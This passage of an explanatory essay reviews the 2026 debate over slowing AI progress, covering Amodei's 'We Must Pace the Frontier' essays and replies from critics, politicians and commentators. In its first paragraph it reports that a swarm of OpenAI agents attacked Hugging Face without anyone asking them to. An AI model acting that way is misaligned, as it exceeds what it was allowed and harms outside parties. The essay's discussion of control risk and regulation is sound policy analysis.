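*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities. It begins with the death of Amodei's father from a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei's own survival of a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Bostrom uses deaths like his father's to argue for speed, but Amodei now thinks the danger of losing control of AI justifies taking longer. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face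 without anyone asking them to.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. That is close to the 16-month pause in the worked example, although he wants training to continue while companies spend more time on safety. He also writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that slower progress would allow more public debate.

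In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also rejects treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, since developers' choices change the risk. The timing model represents this effect through the speed of safety progress. Mowshowitz objects in his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risk acceptably small but hardly argues for it.

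Opponents of a slowdown talked about national power. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. Amodei shares some of the American concern. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

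A country's lead in AI may help protect some of the five objects of concern, but it is not one of them. Someone who fears that an authoritarian state would use AI to crush human freedom has reason to want democracies to stay ahead, but also to ask how much racing adds to the risk of losing everything else. Someone who wants the lead for its own sake would see little value in a safer launch if a rival got there first.

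In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leading company helps set the speed limit, it may choose one that protects its lead, even if its concern is sincere.

Laws would partly address this objection, because elected representatives would set the limits. But laws would still fall far short of Häggström's standard. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a law that every American supported would leave out about 96% of the people a launch would put at risk.
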